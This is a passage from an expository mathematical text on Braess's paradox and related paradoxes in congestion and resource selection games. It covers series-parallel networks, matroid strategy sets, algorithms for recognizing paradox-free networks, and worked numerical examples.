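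The same is true in any resource selection game. Populations with equal equilibrium costs form a cost class. Each resource belongs to the class of the highest-cost population allowed to use it. Populations with lower costs don't use that resource, because its cost is at least as high as the highest-cost population's equilibrium cost. The loads on a class's resources are the same as if one population, with the combined demand of the class, could use all of them. Populations in a class may be allowed different resources, but these differences don't affect the loads as long as the populations' costs stay equal.

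If the loads on a class's resources are unique, they are also comonotone, meaning that they rise or fall together even when some populations grow and others shrink. If demands in the three-road example change from 3 and 3 to 5 and 2, the total rises from 6 to 7 and each road's load rises by 1/3, even though β has shrunk. A planner who sees traffic increase on one road can therefore infer that it has increased on the other two.

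Loads on roads used by different classes can change in opposite directions. When α has a demand of 1 and β has a demand of 6, α uses road 1 and β uses roads 2 and 3. If the demands change to 2 and 5, the load on road 1 rises from 1 to 2, while the load on road 2 falls from 4 to 3.5 and the load on road 3 falls from 2 to 1.5.

Flat costs can also break the pattern within a class. Suppose roads 1 and 3 always cost 1 and road 2 costs its load. If α has a demand of 2 and β has none, one unit of traffic takes road 1 and one takes road 2. If β has a demand of 2 and α has none, one unit takes road 2 and one takes road 3. The total demand is the same in both cases and all three roads cost 1, but the load on road 1 is lower in the second case and the load on road 3 is higher.

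Within a region, the set of cheapest resources changes only when the combined demand of some class crosses a threshold. This also holds for curved cost functions. For instance, if the three roads have costs of $x^2+1$, $x^2$ and $x^2+2$, the thresholds are total demands of 1 and $1+\sqrt2$ while α and β have equal costs.

The set of cheapest resources can change many times as demands vary. A single population choosing one of $m$ resources starts using them in a fixed order as its demand grows, so it has at most $m$ different sets of cheapest resources. Cominetti and colleagues construct a game in which one population can use all $m$ resources and each of the other populations can use only one. Depending on the others' demands, the first population's cheapest resources can be any of the $2^m-1$ nonempty sets.

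### Why displacement cannot help anyone else

Newcomers displace some players in resource selection games, but the departures offset only part of the added load. When α grows from 3 to 4.5 in the three-road example, half a unit of β's traffic moves from road 2 to road 3, leaving 1.5 of the original 2 units on road 2. But α adds a full unit to road 2, so the load there still rises.

Newcomers to one resource can push some of its users onto a second, whose users may in turn move to a third. Each person who moves frees one place and takes another, so the total load doesn't change. Users leave a resource because its cost has risen relative to their alternatives, and they stop leaving once enough have gone to restore the balance, so no resource ends up with fewer users than it had before the newcomers arrived. The displacement may not reach every resource, and those it doesn't reach keep their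 old costs.

In Fisk's network, an a-to-c traveller who switches to the direct road leaves two roads and joins one, so each new a-to-b traveller increases the total load on the three roads by only two-thirds. In a resource selection game, each new player always increases the total load by exactly one.

The contradiction proof fails at the same point because it compares the costs of two single resources, $r$ and $s$, that are open to the same population. An a-to-c traveller compares the direct road with a route made of two roads, so the cost of road bc can fall while the cost of the route through it rises. A version of the proof still works for some strategies with several resources, in particular those that form the bases of a matroid, a structure in which players can exchange resources one at a time.

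### Opening a resource to more players

Adding players never lowers the cost of any resource, but giving existing players more choice can help some and harm others. Suppose the cost of each of two resources equals the number of players using it, three players are confined to resource 1, and one player is confined to resource 2. The costs are 3 and 1. If the three players gain access to resource 2, one of them moves there, and the cost falls from 3 to 2 for those three players but rises from 1 to 2 for the fourth.

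This does not contradict the theorem, because the three players have moved from the population confined to resource 1 to a population that may use either resource, so one population shrank while the other grew. When the three leave, the cost of resource 1 falls from 3 to 0 and the cost of resource 2 stays at 1. When they return with the wider choice, both costs rise to 2. Each step agrees with the theorem, but together they lower the cost of resource 1 from 3 to 2 and raise the cost of resource 2 from 1 to 2.

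The total cost falls from 10 to 8 in this example, but it rises in others. Suppose resource 1 always costs 1 and has one unit of players on it, while resource 2 has a cost equal to its load and has half a unit of players on it. The total cost is 1.25. If the players on resource 1 gain access to resource 2, half of them move there, and its cost rises from 0.5 to 1. The total cost rises to 1.5, and no player's cost falls.

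In a resource selection game, however, a population that gains an extra option never ends up worse off itself. A small change to the contradiction proof shows this. Suppose the population's cost rose, and let $M$ now be the set of resources whose costs have risen, which includes all those the population used before. The total load on $M$ has increased, so some population has moved players into $M$ from a resource outside it. If those players could already use their new resource, it originally cost at least as much as their old one. Its cost has since risen and the old one's has not, so the players would do better to switch back, which contradicts equilibrium. Otherwise, they belong to the population with the new option and have moved to it from a resource outside $M$, which is impossible because that population used no such resource. In Braess's network, by contrast, the new link can raise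 the cost to every driver who has access to it.

### Shops and customers

A shop's location determines which customers can reach it. In *A Mirage of Market Allocation*, Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz (2014) study a game in which sellers first choose locations and customers then choose among the sellers. The second stage is a resource selection game, so the locations determine the number of customers at each shop, and each seller can predict the effect of moving.

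In the main example, the sellers are internet providers that choose how much delay their connections have. In another, the sellers are wine shops that choose how far to be from a railway station where shoppers arrive. Each shopper goes to the shop with the fewest customers within the distance they are willing to walk, because shoppers like their wine to be exclusive. Each shop wants as many customers as possible and, among locations that attract equally many, prefers the one farthest from the station, where property is cheaper.

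Suppose there are four shops and 2,000 shoppers, whose walking limits are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes. The only equilibrium, apart from swapping which seller is where, has shops 0, 5, 10 and 15 minutes from the station, with 500 customers each. Shoppers with limits below 5 minutes use the nearest shop, those with limits between 5 and 10 use the next, and so on.

The formula for the highest cost shows why the seller at 5 minutes does not move. The cost to a shopper is the number of customers in the shop, and the only sets of shops that matter are the nearest one, the nearest two, the nearest three and all four. If the seller moves out to 7 minutes, 700 shoppers can reach only the nearest shop, so it has 700 customers and the other three share the remaining 1,300, or about 433 each. If the seller instead moves in to 3 minutes, every shop still has 500 customers, so the seller pays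 more for the site without gaining any customers.

If the seller moves back from 7 minutes to 5, the shop becomes accessible to 200 more people. It goes from 433 customers to 500, the nearest shop drops from 700 to 500, and the two farther shops also gain customers. Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz prove that a shop that moves closer to the station never loses customers, that shops closer than its new site never gain any, and that shops farther than its old site never lose any. They also prove that no shop gains or loses more customers than the number of people whose access to the moving shop changed, which is 200 here.

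They use these bounds to study what happens when sellers keep adjusting. If the sellers take turns, each moving to its best location given the others, they reach the equilibrium after at most as many rounds as there are sellers. If they all move at once, they may never reach it. For example, four sellers who start at the station would each move out to 15 minutes, because they could do so without losing customers. Each would then gain most by returning to the station, and the cycle would repeat.

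At the equilibrium, every seller serves a separate part of the market and seems not to compete for the others' customers. A regulator might mistake this for an illegal agreement to divide the market, although each seller is only acting in its own interest. As possible evidence, Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz point to grocery shops in Israel, which stock food with different levels of kosher supervision at the same prices. In their early observations, the number of shops at each level, weighted by size, roughly matched the number of customers who required it. This is weak support for the model, since many other theories of competition would probably also predict that shops follow demand.

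In one extension, shoppers want both wine and olive oil and have a limit on the length of their round trip. Sellers then prefer sites that don't require a detour from sellers of the other product. Under a condition on the shops' market shares, the only arrangements that no group of sellers can improve on put all the shops on one straight street leading from the station. Each shopper now chooses a pair of shops, so the customers' stage is no longer a resource selection game.

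## Series-parallel networks with one population and with several

Routes on a road network usually combine several resources, unlike strategies in a resource selection game, and the paradoxes depend on how the routes overlap. Whether the paradoxes can occur depends on the shape of the network and, when there are several populations, also on which routes each population may use.

### Building a network from pieces

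A series-parallel network is either a single edge or two smaller series-parallel networks joined in series or in parallel. Joining in series makes the destination of one network the origin of the next, while joining in parallel gives both networks the same origin and destination.

Running the construction backwards also gives a simple test. A network is series-parallel if it can be reduced to a single edge by repeatedly merging two edges that connect the same two nodes, or that meet at an intermediate node with no other edges. In Braess's four-node network without the link, the two roads through junction A merge into one, as do the two through B, and the two resulting roads then merge. With the link, no roads can be merged, because three roads meet at each junction and no two roads connect the same nodes.

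For one population on a series-parallel network, Cominetti and colleagues prove that one can choose the equilibria so that no edge's load falls as demand grows. The proof splits the network into the two pieces it was built from. If the pieces are in series, all the traffic passes through both, so both receive the full increase in demand. If they are in parallel, each acts like a single road whose cost depends only on the traffic entering it and, by Hall's theorem, never falls as that traffic grows. The choice between them is therefore a resource selection game, and neither piece loses traffic. Repeating the argument inside each piece extends the result to every edge.

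It also follows that once a road is on a lowest-cost route, it stays on one as demand grows. The set of such roads can therefore change at most as many times as there are roads, whereas on other networks it can change exponentially many times.

### Why Braess's paradox cannot occur

Milchtaich proved in 2006 that Braess's paradox also cannot occur in series-parallel networks with one population. A short proof compares two traffic patterns on the same network, with loads $x$ and $y$, where $x$ has at least as much total traffic. Some route then has a positive load on every road under $x$, and each of these loads is at least as large as under $y$.

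This is obvious for a single edge. For pieces in series, we can join a suitable route through the first piece to one through the second. For pieces in parallel, at least one piece carries traffic under $x$ and carries no more under $y$ than under $x$, since otherwise $x$ would have less total traffic than $y$. That piece contains a suitable route.

Now let $x$ be the equilibrium loads before an improvement and $y$ the loads after it, and let $p$ be the route just described. Every road on $p$ had traffic before the improvement, so $p$ was one of the cheapest routes. If the improvement changes the cost functions from $c$ to $c'$ and the equilibrium cost from $\lambda$ to $\lambda'$, then

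$$\lambda'\le\sum_{r\in p}c'_r(y_r)\le\sum_{r\in p}c_r(x_r)=\lambda .$$

The improvement may lower costs, demand or both. It may also open a new road, if the network including the new road is series-parallel.

In the four-node network at a demand of 1, opening the link raises the loads on roads OA, AB and BD. Each of the three routes includes at least one of these roads, so no route avoids an increase in load.

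### Every other network contains the four-node pattern

If a network is not series-parallel, and every edge lies on some route, it contains Braess's four-node network. Each of the five roads in Braess's network may be a path of several edges, and further paths may connect Braess's network to the origin and destination. These paths meet only at their ends. Two adjacent city blocks with two-way streets are enough to contain Braess's network for trips between opposite corners.

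Chen, Diao and Hu (2016), in *Network Characterizations for Excluding Braess's Paradox*, show how to choose costs that produce the paradox on any such network. One edge on each of the pattern's four outer paths gets the cost of the matching road in the four-node example. The other edges in the pattern have zero cost, and all edges outside it have costs so high that no player uses them. The network then behaves like that example, with both the paradox and the falling load on the link. All these costs are affine, so allowing only affine costs would not make any more networks safe.

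The theorem concerns whether some choice of costs can produce a paradox. A network that contains the pattern may still have no paradox with its actual costs, as was the case for most of the five-road networks that Moreira and Zverovich studied.

### One-way and two-way roads

Milchtaich's theorem, which Murchland had asserted without proof in 1970, is about undirected networks, in which people can travel along each edge in either direction. An undirected network is series-parallel exactly when no two routes use the same edge in opposite directions. The four-node network is not series-parallel if its link is open both ways, because one route crosses the link from A to B and another from B to A.

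Chen, Diao and Hu prove that the criterion is the same for directed networks, where every edge is one-way. A directed network in which every edge lies on some route excludes the paradox exactly when it is series-parallel. This holds even though no two routes can use an edge in opposite directions, which might be expected to make more networks safe.

For directed networks with cycles, the proof finds two routes that visit some nodes $u$ and $v$ in opposite orders, the first reaching $u$ before $v$. The second route leaves the first before $u$, goes to $v$ and then $u$, and rejoins the first beyond $v$. If $u$ and $v$ are as far apart as possible on the second route, its detours to $v$ and from $u$ do not meet. These detours and the first route form the four-node pattern, with the first route's stretch from $u$ to $v$ as the link. Networks without cycles need a separate argument.

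The condition that every edge lies on a route matters more for directed networks, where some roads may belong to no route because a route never visits a node twice. Suppose we reverse road OB in the four-node network, so that it leads back to the origin. Nobody uses it, and the other four roads form a series-parallel network, which is safe. If all five roads were two-way, the paradox could occur. However, making the roads of a safe two-way network one-way never makes it unsafe.

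These results also assume that everyone has the same cost on a given road. Milchtaich showed that if people's costs may differ, the paradox is ruled out in an undirected network only if each route has a road that belongs to no other route. Two pairs of parallel roads in series fail this test, although they form a series-parallel network, because each road belongs to two routes. The test does not work for directed networks. In the four-node network with a one-way link, each of the three routes has a road of its own, but the paradox still occurs.

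### Why the shape is not enough for several populations

Fisk's network is series-parallel as a network from a to c, because roads ab and bc are in series with each other and in parallel with road ac. Even so, one population's growth can lower another's cost.

Chen, Diao and Hu give an example of Braess's paradox on a series-parallel network with two populations, each of size 1. Population 1 can take a direct road that always costs 2, or a longer route that is free except for its middle road, whose cost equals its load. Population 2 has to use the middle road. At equilibrium everyone uses the middle road, which costs 2. If one of the free roads leading to or from it closes, population 1 moves to the direct road, where its cost is still 2, and population 2's cost falls to 1.

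Cominetti and colleagues show that every congestion game has an equivalent on a series-parallel network, provided that each population may use only certain routes. The network has a pair of parallel edges for each resource, the first with the resource's cost and the second a zero-cost bypass, and the pairs are joined in series. A strategy becomes a route that takes the first edge for each resource in the strategy and the bypass for every other resource. All populations have the same origin and destination, and each may use only the routes that represent its original strategies. The costs and equilibria are unchanged.

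For Braess's network, this gives a chain of five pairs of edges with 32 possible routes, but drivers may use only three of them. Fisk's network needs only two bypasses, one beside road ab and one beside road bc. The a-to-b travellers take road ab and then the second bypass, while the b-to-c travellers take the first bypass and then road bc. The a-to-c travellers may not use either bypass. Both redrawn networks are series-parallel and still have their paradoxes, so the route restrictions must cause them.

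Cominetti and colleagues know of no result on whether every congestion game also has an equivalent routing game without such restrictions.

### Jobs that pass through several stages

Cominetti and colleagues define a class of games in which restricted routes do no harm. The starting point is a set of resource selection games, which one can join in two ways if they share no resources:

- In a series joining, each new population combines a population from the first game with one from the second. Its members choose a strategy from each game, and every combination is allowed.
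- In a parallel joining, the two games stand side by side. Each population keeps its old strategies and gains none from the other game.

Games built by any number of these steps are constrained series-parallel games. Cominetti and colleagues illustrate them with jobs that pass through several processing stages, each with its own machines. A job of a given type may use only some of the machines at each stage.

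Suppose a workshop cuts its jobs and then paints them. Steel jobs can use cutting machines 1 and 2, and wooden jobs can use machines 2 and 3. Small jobs can use either painting booth, but large jobs fit only in booth 5. This makes four populations. Initially there are 2 units each of small steel and small wooden jobs, and 1 unit each of large steel and large wooden jobs. The quantity of small steel jobs then rises from 2 to 3.5 units.

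| Machine or booth | Cost at load $x$ | Open to | Load before | Load after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | $x+1$ | steel | 2 | 2.5 |
| Machine 2 | $x$ | steel, wood | 3 | 3.5 |
| Machine 3 | $x+2$ | wood | 1 | 1.5 |
| Booth 4 | $x$ | small | 3 | 3.75 |
| Booth 5 | $x$ | small, large | 3 | 3.75 |

Every load rises, and the cost of each job rises from 6 to 7.25.

In a series joining, a job can change its cutting machine without changing its booth, so at equilibrium it uses the lowest-cost machine open to it at each stage. Each stage is therefore in equilibrium by itself. The first stage's demand of steel jobs counts both small and large ones, so adding small steel jobs raises the demand of steel jobs at the first stage and of small jobs at the second, and lowers no other demand. By the theorem for resource selection games, no load needs to fall at either stage.

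The proof for a parallel joining is immediate because the two games share neither resources nor players, so adding players to one leaves the other unchanged. Both operations preserve the property, so it holds for every game they can produce. As with single resources, if costs are flat, the property may hold only for suitably chosen equilibria.

Each population's cost is the sum of its costs at the stages it passes through, so it cannot fall either. Growth in one population therefore never benefits another, and the total cost never falls.

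The construction can also represent jobs that skip some stages. For example, in a workshop with four stages, some types may need only the first and last, so a parallel joining adds a bypass around the middle stages for them. But no type may choose between the bypass and the middle stages, unlike the a-to-c travellers in Fisk's network, who choose between two routes.

The choices at different stages must also be independent. If steel jobs from machine 1 had to go to booth 4 and those from machine 2 to booth 5, machine 2 and booth 5 would be complements, like roads ab and bc in Fisk's network.

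### Conditions on the routes

Constrained series-parallel games also have a description in terms of routes. Cominetti and colleagues prove that they are equivalent to the games on a network with a common origin and destination that satisfy three conditions:

1. The network is series-parallel.
2. All the routes open to a population visit the same nodes in the same order.
3. If two of a population's routes use different edges between two consecutive nodes, the routes that result from exchanging those edges are also open to it.

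Given the second condition, the third means that a player can follow one permitted route to any intermediate node and then continue along another.

Braess's original network fails the first condition. It also fails the second, because some routes go through A and others through B. Fisk's redrawn network fails the second because the direct road from a to c skips b. The redrawn version of Braess's network satisfies the first two conditions but not the third. One route uses roads OA and AD, and another uses OB and BD. Swapping their choices at the pair of edges for OA leaves the first with only AD and the second with OA, OB and BD, and neither set is a route in the original network.

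Counting routes is a quick way to check the third condition. In a chain of two-edge pairs, a population that satisfies the condition has one or two choices at each pair, so its number of routes must be a power of 2. Drivers in Braess's network have three routes, so they fail this check.

Routing by one population on a series-parallel network can also violate these conditions, although its loads never fall. In the four-node network without the link, drivers choose between a route through A and a route through B. The two routes visit different nodes, and a parallel joining would not let one population choose between them. A small extension of the definition lets a series-parallel network replace a single resource in the initial resource selection games, provided that everyone who enters the network can use all its routes. The network then acts as a single resource whose cost never falls as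 more traffic enters. The proof for the two kinds of joining still works, and the extended class includes all single-population routing on series-parallel networks.

Cominetti and colleagues leave open how to recognize a constrained series-parallel game from a list of its strategies. Redrawing the game with bypasses and then checking the third condition can reject a game that belongs to the class. For example, a game in which a single population chooses between resources 1 and 2 is in the class by definition. But in the redrawn network, an exchange produces one route that uses both resources and another that uses neither, so the condition fails.

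### Several origins and destinations

Chen, Diao and Hu determined which road networks are immune to the Braess paradox when there are several populations and people may take any route from their origin to their destination. In their version of the paradox, closing some roads lowers the cost of at least one population and raises the cost of none.

A series-parallel network is a chain of one or more blocks. Neighbouring blocks meet at a node that every route must pass through, and no such node lies inside a block. A block may be a single road or contain several routes. The criterion applies to networks in which every road lies on some population's route. Such a network excludes the paradox exactly when two conditions hold. First, the routes of each population form a series-parallel network. Second, any roads that two populations share make up complete blocks of both populations' networks,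 and each shared block has the same two end nodes for both.

These conditions are sufficient because everyone who passes through a shared block has the same routes through it, so the populations in the block act as one and the block acts as a single resource. Each population passes through a fixed set of blocks, and its cost is the sum of their costs. These costs cannot rise when roads improve or demands fall, so the conditions also exclude the strong Braess paradox and negative cross effects.

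In Fisk's network, the three roads open to the a-to-c travellers form one block, and the a-to-b travellers share only one of those roads, so the second condition fails. It also fails on a two-way ring road if two populations travel between different pairs of places, because both can use the whole ring but their end nodes differ.

The second condition is compatible with the safety of resource selection games, because the two results allow different roads to change. In the three-road example, α and β share only road 2. To draw this as an ordinary road network, we have to add free access roads connecting each population to the roads it may use. Road 2 is then not a complete block of either population's network, so the network is unsafe. The criterion also covers changes to the access roads, and opening α's access to road 2 can raise β's cost by giving α a new option. If the access roads are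 always free and open, only roads 1, 2 and 3 can change, and the theorem for resource selection games applies.

If a two-way network allows the paradox with one population, some choice of one-way directions for its roads still allows it. This can fail with two populations, and Chen, Diao and Hu give a two-way network where every choice of directions removes the paradox.

### Recognizing safe networks

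For one population on an undirected network, an algorithm can discard the edges that lie on no route and test whether the rest is series-parallel. Both steps take time proportional to the size of the network.

The first step is much harder on a directed network. An edge from $u$ to $v$ lies on a route only if some path from the origin to $u$ shares no node with some path from $v$ to the destination. Deciding whether such a pair of paths exists is NP-complete. Chen, Diao and Hu therefore thought an efficient algorithm for recognizing safe directed networks was unlikely to exist.

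Cenciarelli, Gorla and Salvo (2016), in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Detecting the Possibility of Braess Paradox*, proved them wrong by showing how to search for the four-node pattern without first finding the unused edges, a problem they confirmed is NP-hard. A directed network allows the paradox exactly when it contains this pattern, even if some of its edges lie on no route. Their algorithm takes $O(nm^2)$ time for a network with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges.

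*A Faster Algorithm for Recognizing Directed Graphs Invulnerable to Braess's Paradox* (Matsubayashi and Saito, 2023) reduced this to $O(m^2)$. The algorithm finds the nodes that all routes pass through and splits the network there into pieces in series. It then splits each piece into parallel pieces and repeats both steps. If only single edges remain at the end, the network is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the four-node pattern. For a safe network, it also returns exactly the edges that lie on routes, which makes it useful for several populations. With $k$ pairs of origins and destinations, the complete test takes $O(km^2)$ time, compared with $O(knm^2)$ for an earlier method.

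Adding a road to an unsafe network never makes it safe, so a planner needs to recheck only safe networks as they grow. *An Incremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (Fiorenza and Gorla, 2026) does this for one population by examining only the previously unused edges that a new edge might bring into use. Checking the network as $m$ edges are added one by one takes $O(m^2)$ time in total, the same order as a single test of the finished network. *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2026) covers edge removal.

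## Which strategy sets rule the paradoxes out

The shape of a network is a useful guide to the paradoxes only when strategies are routes. A firm that leases lines to link its offices, or stores copies of its data on several servers, also chooses a combination of resources, but not a route from an origin to a destination. In such games, whether the paradoxes can occur depends on how players can turn one strategy into another.

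Which strategy sets rule the paradoxes out also depends on what counts as a paradox. In the strong Braess paradox, reducing cost functions or demands raises some population's equilibrium cost. In the weak one, it raises the equilibrium cost of some resource. A population's cost is the sum of its resources' costs, so every strong paradox is also a weak one. The converse is false, because the cost of one of a population's resources may rise while the cost of another falls by more.

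### Exchanging resources one at a time

The strategy sets that exclude even the weak paradox are those whose strategies are the bases of a matroid. This means that for any two strategies $X$ and $Y$, any resource in $X$ but not in $Y$ can be replaced by some resource in $Y$ but not in $X$, and the result is again a strategy.

For example, suppose each player stores copies of a file on any $k$ of $n$ servers. A player who gives up one server can replace it with any other server that player isn't already using, so the exchange is always possible. When $k=1$, each player chooses a single resource.

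Spanning trees are a less obvious example. A firm wants to connect all its offices with as few leased lines as possible, so it chooses lines that link every office without forming a loop. If it gives up one line, the offices split into two groups. Any other spanning tree contains a line between these groups, and adding it reconnects them. With three offices, any two of the three possible lines form a spanning tree, so the firm's choice is the same as choosing two of three servers.

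Fujishige and colleagues give another example, in which players serve customers in several areas. Each area has a list of suitable data centres, and a player must use a different centre for each area. The lists may overlap.

All the bases of a matroid contain the same number of resources, so the family {ab, c}, in which players use either resources a and b together or resource c alone, is not a matroid. The sets in the family {ab, cd} are of equal size, but it is not a matroid either, because a player using ab who replaces a with c or d gets bc or bd, and neither is an available strategy.

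Adding players to a game with three servers shows the effect of exchange. At load $x$, servers 1, 2 and 3 cost $x$, $x+1$ and $x+2$. There are three units of players, and each player uses two servers. The equilibrium loads are 3, 2 and 1, so every server costs 3 and each player's total cost is 6. Then one unit of new players arrives who can use only server 1. The loads become 10/3, 7/3 and 4/3, and every server costs 10/3. The newcomers displace 2/3 of a unit of the original players from server 1. Half of these move to server 2 and keep server 3, while the other half move to server 3 and keep server 2. In Fisk's network, by contrast, a displaced traveller leaves two roads and joins only one.

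### Why exchange keeps resource costs in order

Fujishige and colleagues prove that a system of strategy sets is immune to the weak paradox if and only if each population's minimal strategies are the bases of a matroid. A minimal strategy is one that contains no other available strategy. Non-minimal strategies don't affect the result because a player using one can drop the surplus resources without increasing their cost. The condition applies to each population separately, so it does not depend on which resources the populations share.

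The proof that matroids are safe resembles the one for resource selection games. Suppose that an improvement changes the cost functions from $c$ to $c'$ while demands stay the same, and that the equilibrium loads change from $x$ to $x'$. If the cost of some resource $e$ rises, its load must have risen, because its cost function has not. The exchange property then guarantees a resource $f$ whose load has fallen, such that players could have shifted a little load from $f$ to $e$ in the old equilibrium and could shift a little from $e$ to $f$ in the new one. Neither shift can save them anything, so

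$$c_f(x_f)\le c_e(x_e)<c'_e(x'_e)\le c'_f(x'_f)\le c_f(x_f),$$

which is impossible. The last inequality holds because $f$ has lost load and its cost function has not risen.

When demand falls, the argument needs one more step. We first remove the departing players from the old equilibrium in proportion to the strategies their population was using, which raises no load. We then compare the remaining loads with the new equilibrium in the same way. Since a fall in demand never raises a resource's cost, growth in demand never lowers it. Growth in one population therefore cannot benefit another population or reduce the total cost.

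This result applies to the workshop that cuts and then paints its jobs. Each type of job needs one cutting machine from one list and one painting booth from another, and the possible pairs are the bases of a matroid.

If a population's minimal strategies are not the bases of a matroid, some improvement causes a weak paradox. For suitable resource costs, two of its strategies cost the same and less than all the rest, and one of the two contains at least two resources that the other lacks. Suppose the players are divided between these two strategies, and the cost of one of those extra resources falls slightly. Some players then switch to the strategy that contains it, which raises the load and cost of the other extra resources.

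Chen and colleagues give an example with the family {ab, cd}, which corresponds to Braess's network without the link. Resources a and c each cost $x$ at load $x$, b always costs 1, and d is free. With one unit of players, everyone uses c and d at a cost of 1. If b becomes free, half of them move to a and b, and everyone's cost falls to 1/2, but the cost of resource a rises from 0 to 1/2.

This weak paradox harms nobody, because the only players who use resource a also benefit from the lower cost of resource b. It would harm a second population that used a without b. If every resource has a population that can use only that resource, the weak and strong paradoxes can occur in exactly the same systems.

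Chen and colleagues show that when one population may take any route between two points, the matroid condition holds only if the network consists of bundles of parallel roads joined end to end. In any other series-parallel network, the weak paradox can occur but the strong one cannot.

### When populations may share resources in any pattern

Suppose we know which combinations of resources each population can use, but not which resources the populations share. For instance, two firms might each need certain types of server, and their suppliers might or might not use the same machines. Fujishige and colleagues prove that a system with at least two populations is immune to the strong paradox under every possible pattern of sharing if and only if each population's minimal strategies are the bases of a matroid.

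They show that the condition is necessary with an example of two populations, each of size 1/2. Population 1 can use either resource e, which always costs 1, or resources f and g together. Population 2 has to use f, whose cost equals its load. Initially, g costs 3, so population 1 uses e at a cost of 1, and population 2 has a cost of 1/2. If the cost of g falls to 0, population 1 switches to f and g, which doubles the load on f. Population 1 still has a cost of 1, but population 2's cost doubles to 1, and the total cost rises from 3/4 to 1.

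Every family that is not a matroid contains the pattern in this example. Fujishige and colleagues show that any such family has two strategies $X$ and $Y$, and three resources that each belong to only one of them, such that every strategy within the union of $X$ and $Y$ uses either the first resource or both of the others. They make the other resources in $X$ and $Y$ free and give all the population's remaining resources prohibitive costs. The population then has to choose between the first resource and the other two together. Letting a second population share one resource of that pair produces the paradox, whatever other strategies the second population has.

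The same pattern produces a paradox when only demands change, but the construction then needs at least three populations. One population chooses between the single resource and the pair, and each of the others uses one resource from the pair, as in Fisk's network.

In practice, the pattern of sharing is often known, and then the matroid condition is stricter than necessary. Series-parallel road networks with one population are immune to the strong paradox, even though most of them violate the matroid condition. Fujishige and colleagues left open which systems are immune when the pattern is fixed, and Chen and colleagues have since answered this.

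### Which strategies can be cheapest together

The response formulas for small changes show that a small cut in a resource's fixed cost harms a population exactly when the resource loses load as that population grows. Whether a system is immune therefore depends on whether growth can ever reduce a resource's load. That depends on which strategies are tied for lowest cost and how steeply each resource's cost rises.

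A menu is the set of all a population's lowest-cost strategies at some choice of strictly positive resource prices. For the family {ab, c}, prices of 1, 1 and 2 for a, b and c make both strategies cost 2, so {ab, c} is a menu. Other prices give the menus {ab} and {c}.

Not every set of strategies is a menu. Suppose that players can use ab, cd, ac or bd. The set {ab, cd} is not a menu, because no prices make ab and cd the only cheapest strategies. Together they use the same four resources as ac and bd, so the two pairs have the same combined cost. If ab and cd are tied for cheapest, neither ac nor bd can cost less, so all four must be tied.

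Given a menu, consider how the loads change when demand grows by one unit. For {ab, c}, if $t$ more units use a and b, then $1-t$ more must use c, so the load responses of a, b and c are $(t,t,1-t)$. If the slopes of their costs are $s_a$, $s_b$ and $s_c$, both strategies remain equally costly when

$$t=\frac{s_c}{s_a+s_b+s_c}.$$

This always lies between 0 and 1, so no load falls. If c is much steeper than the others, the response is close to $(1,1,0)$. If a or b is much steeper, it is close to $(0,0,1)$.

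Chen and colleagues show that, for every menu, the load response is a weighted average of finitely many basic responses, the solutions of the load equations that change as few loads as possible. The slopes affect only the weights. By making some resources much steeper than others, we can bring the average as close as we like to any basic response. Therefore, growth never reduces a load, whatever the slopes, if and only if no basic response has a negative entry.

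### A test for one population

The signs of the basic responses can be read from the augmented incidence matrix. This matrix has a row for each strategy in the menu and a column for each resource, with a 1 where the strategy uses the resource. An extra column of ones, labelled g, represents demand. The matrix for the menu {ab, c} is shown below.

| Strategy | g | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
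| ab | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the linear dependences among the columns matter, and these define another matroid, the column matroid. It is series-parallel if we can reduce the matrix to two nonzero proportional columns by repeating two operations:

- If two columns are proportional, delete one of them.
- If some combination of rows is nonzero in exactly two columns, choose one of the two, keep only those combinations of rows that are zero in it, and then delete it.

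In the matrix above, columns a and b are equal, so we can delete b. The first row is then nonzero only in g and a. If we choose a, only the second row is left, and deleting column a leaves columns g and c, with a single 1 in each. The matroid is therefore series-parallel.

Chen and colleagues proved that, for one population, the system is immune to the strong paradox if and only if the column matroid of every menu is series-parallel. The family {ab, c} is immune because the menus {ab} and {c} each have a single row of ones, which is easy to reduce.

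The column matroid is different from a matroid whose bases are the strategies. If players choose any two of four servers, the matrix has six rows and five columns. The only dependence among the columns is that the four server columns add up to twice column g, so the column matroid is series-parallel. Every menu whose strategies are the bases of a matroid passes the test.

In a road network, two roads in series always appear on the same routes, so they have equal columns in the matrix and count as parallel there, while two parallel roads count as a series pair. A series-parallel structure remains series-parallel after this exchange, so the theorem gives the same criterion as before for one population on a network of one-way roads without cycles.

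### How Braess's network fails

In Braess's network, let a and b be the two roads through junction A, c and d the two roads through junction B, and e the link from A to B. The three routes are ab, cd and ade, and some prices give all three the same total. Their matrix is as follows.

| Route | g | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
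| ade | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No two columns are proportional, and every combination of rows that is not all zeros has at least three nonzero entries, so the reduction cannot begin. The dependent triples of columns are {a, b, e}, {c, d, e}, {g, a, c} and {g, b, d}. If g stands for a return road from the destination to the origin, each triple consists of the roads that meet at one of the four nodes.

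The complete graph on four points, $K_4$, has the same dependences. It has six edges and four triangles, and the columns can be matched with the edges so that the dependent triples are the triangles. Chen and colleagues use a standard theorem that a connected matroid is series-parallel unless it contains one of two patterns, possibly after some columns are removed by deletion or contraction. The $K_4$ pattern is one of the two.

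The failure shows up as a negative basic response. Suppose that the costs of roads a and d rise so steeply with load that their loads hardly change. Adding a driver then requires one driver to leave the link and each of the two outer routes to gain one. The load responses of a, b, c, d and e are $(0,1,1,0,-1)$. This happens in the four-node example at demands between 1 and 2.

If a and d have slope $\alpha$, b and c have slope $\beta$, and the link has slope $\eta$, the link's load response is

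$$\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+2\eta}.$$

The link's load response is negative whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. For example, let a and d cost $6x+3$, b and c cost $3x+13$, and the link cost $3x+6$. With a demand of 1, a third of the drivers take each route, each driver's cost is 21, and the formula gives a load response of −1/5. If the link's fixed cost falls from 6 to 5, the share of drivers using it rises from 33% to 47%, and each driver's cost rises to 21.2.

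### Failures that no road network would reveal

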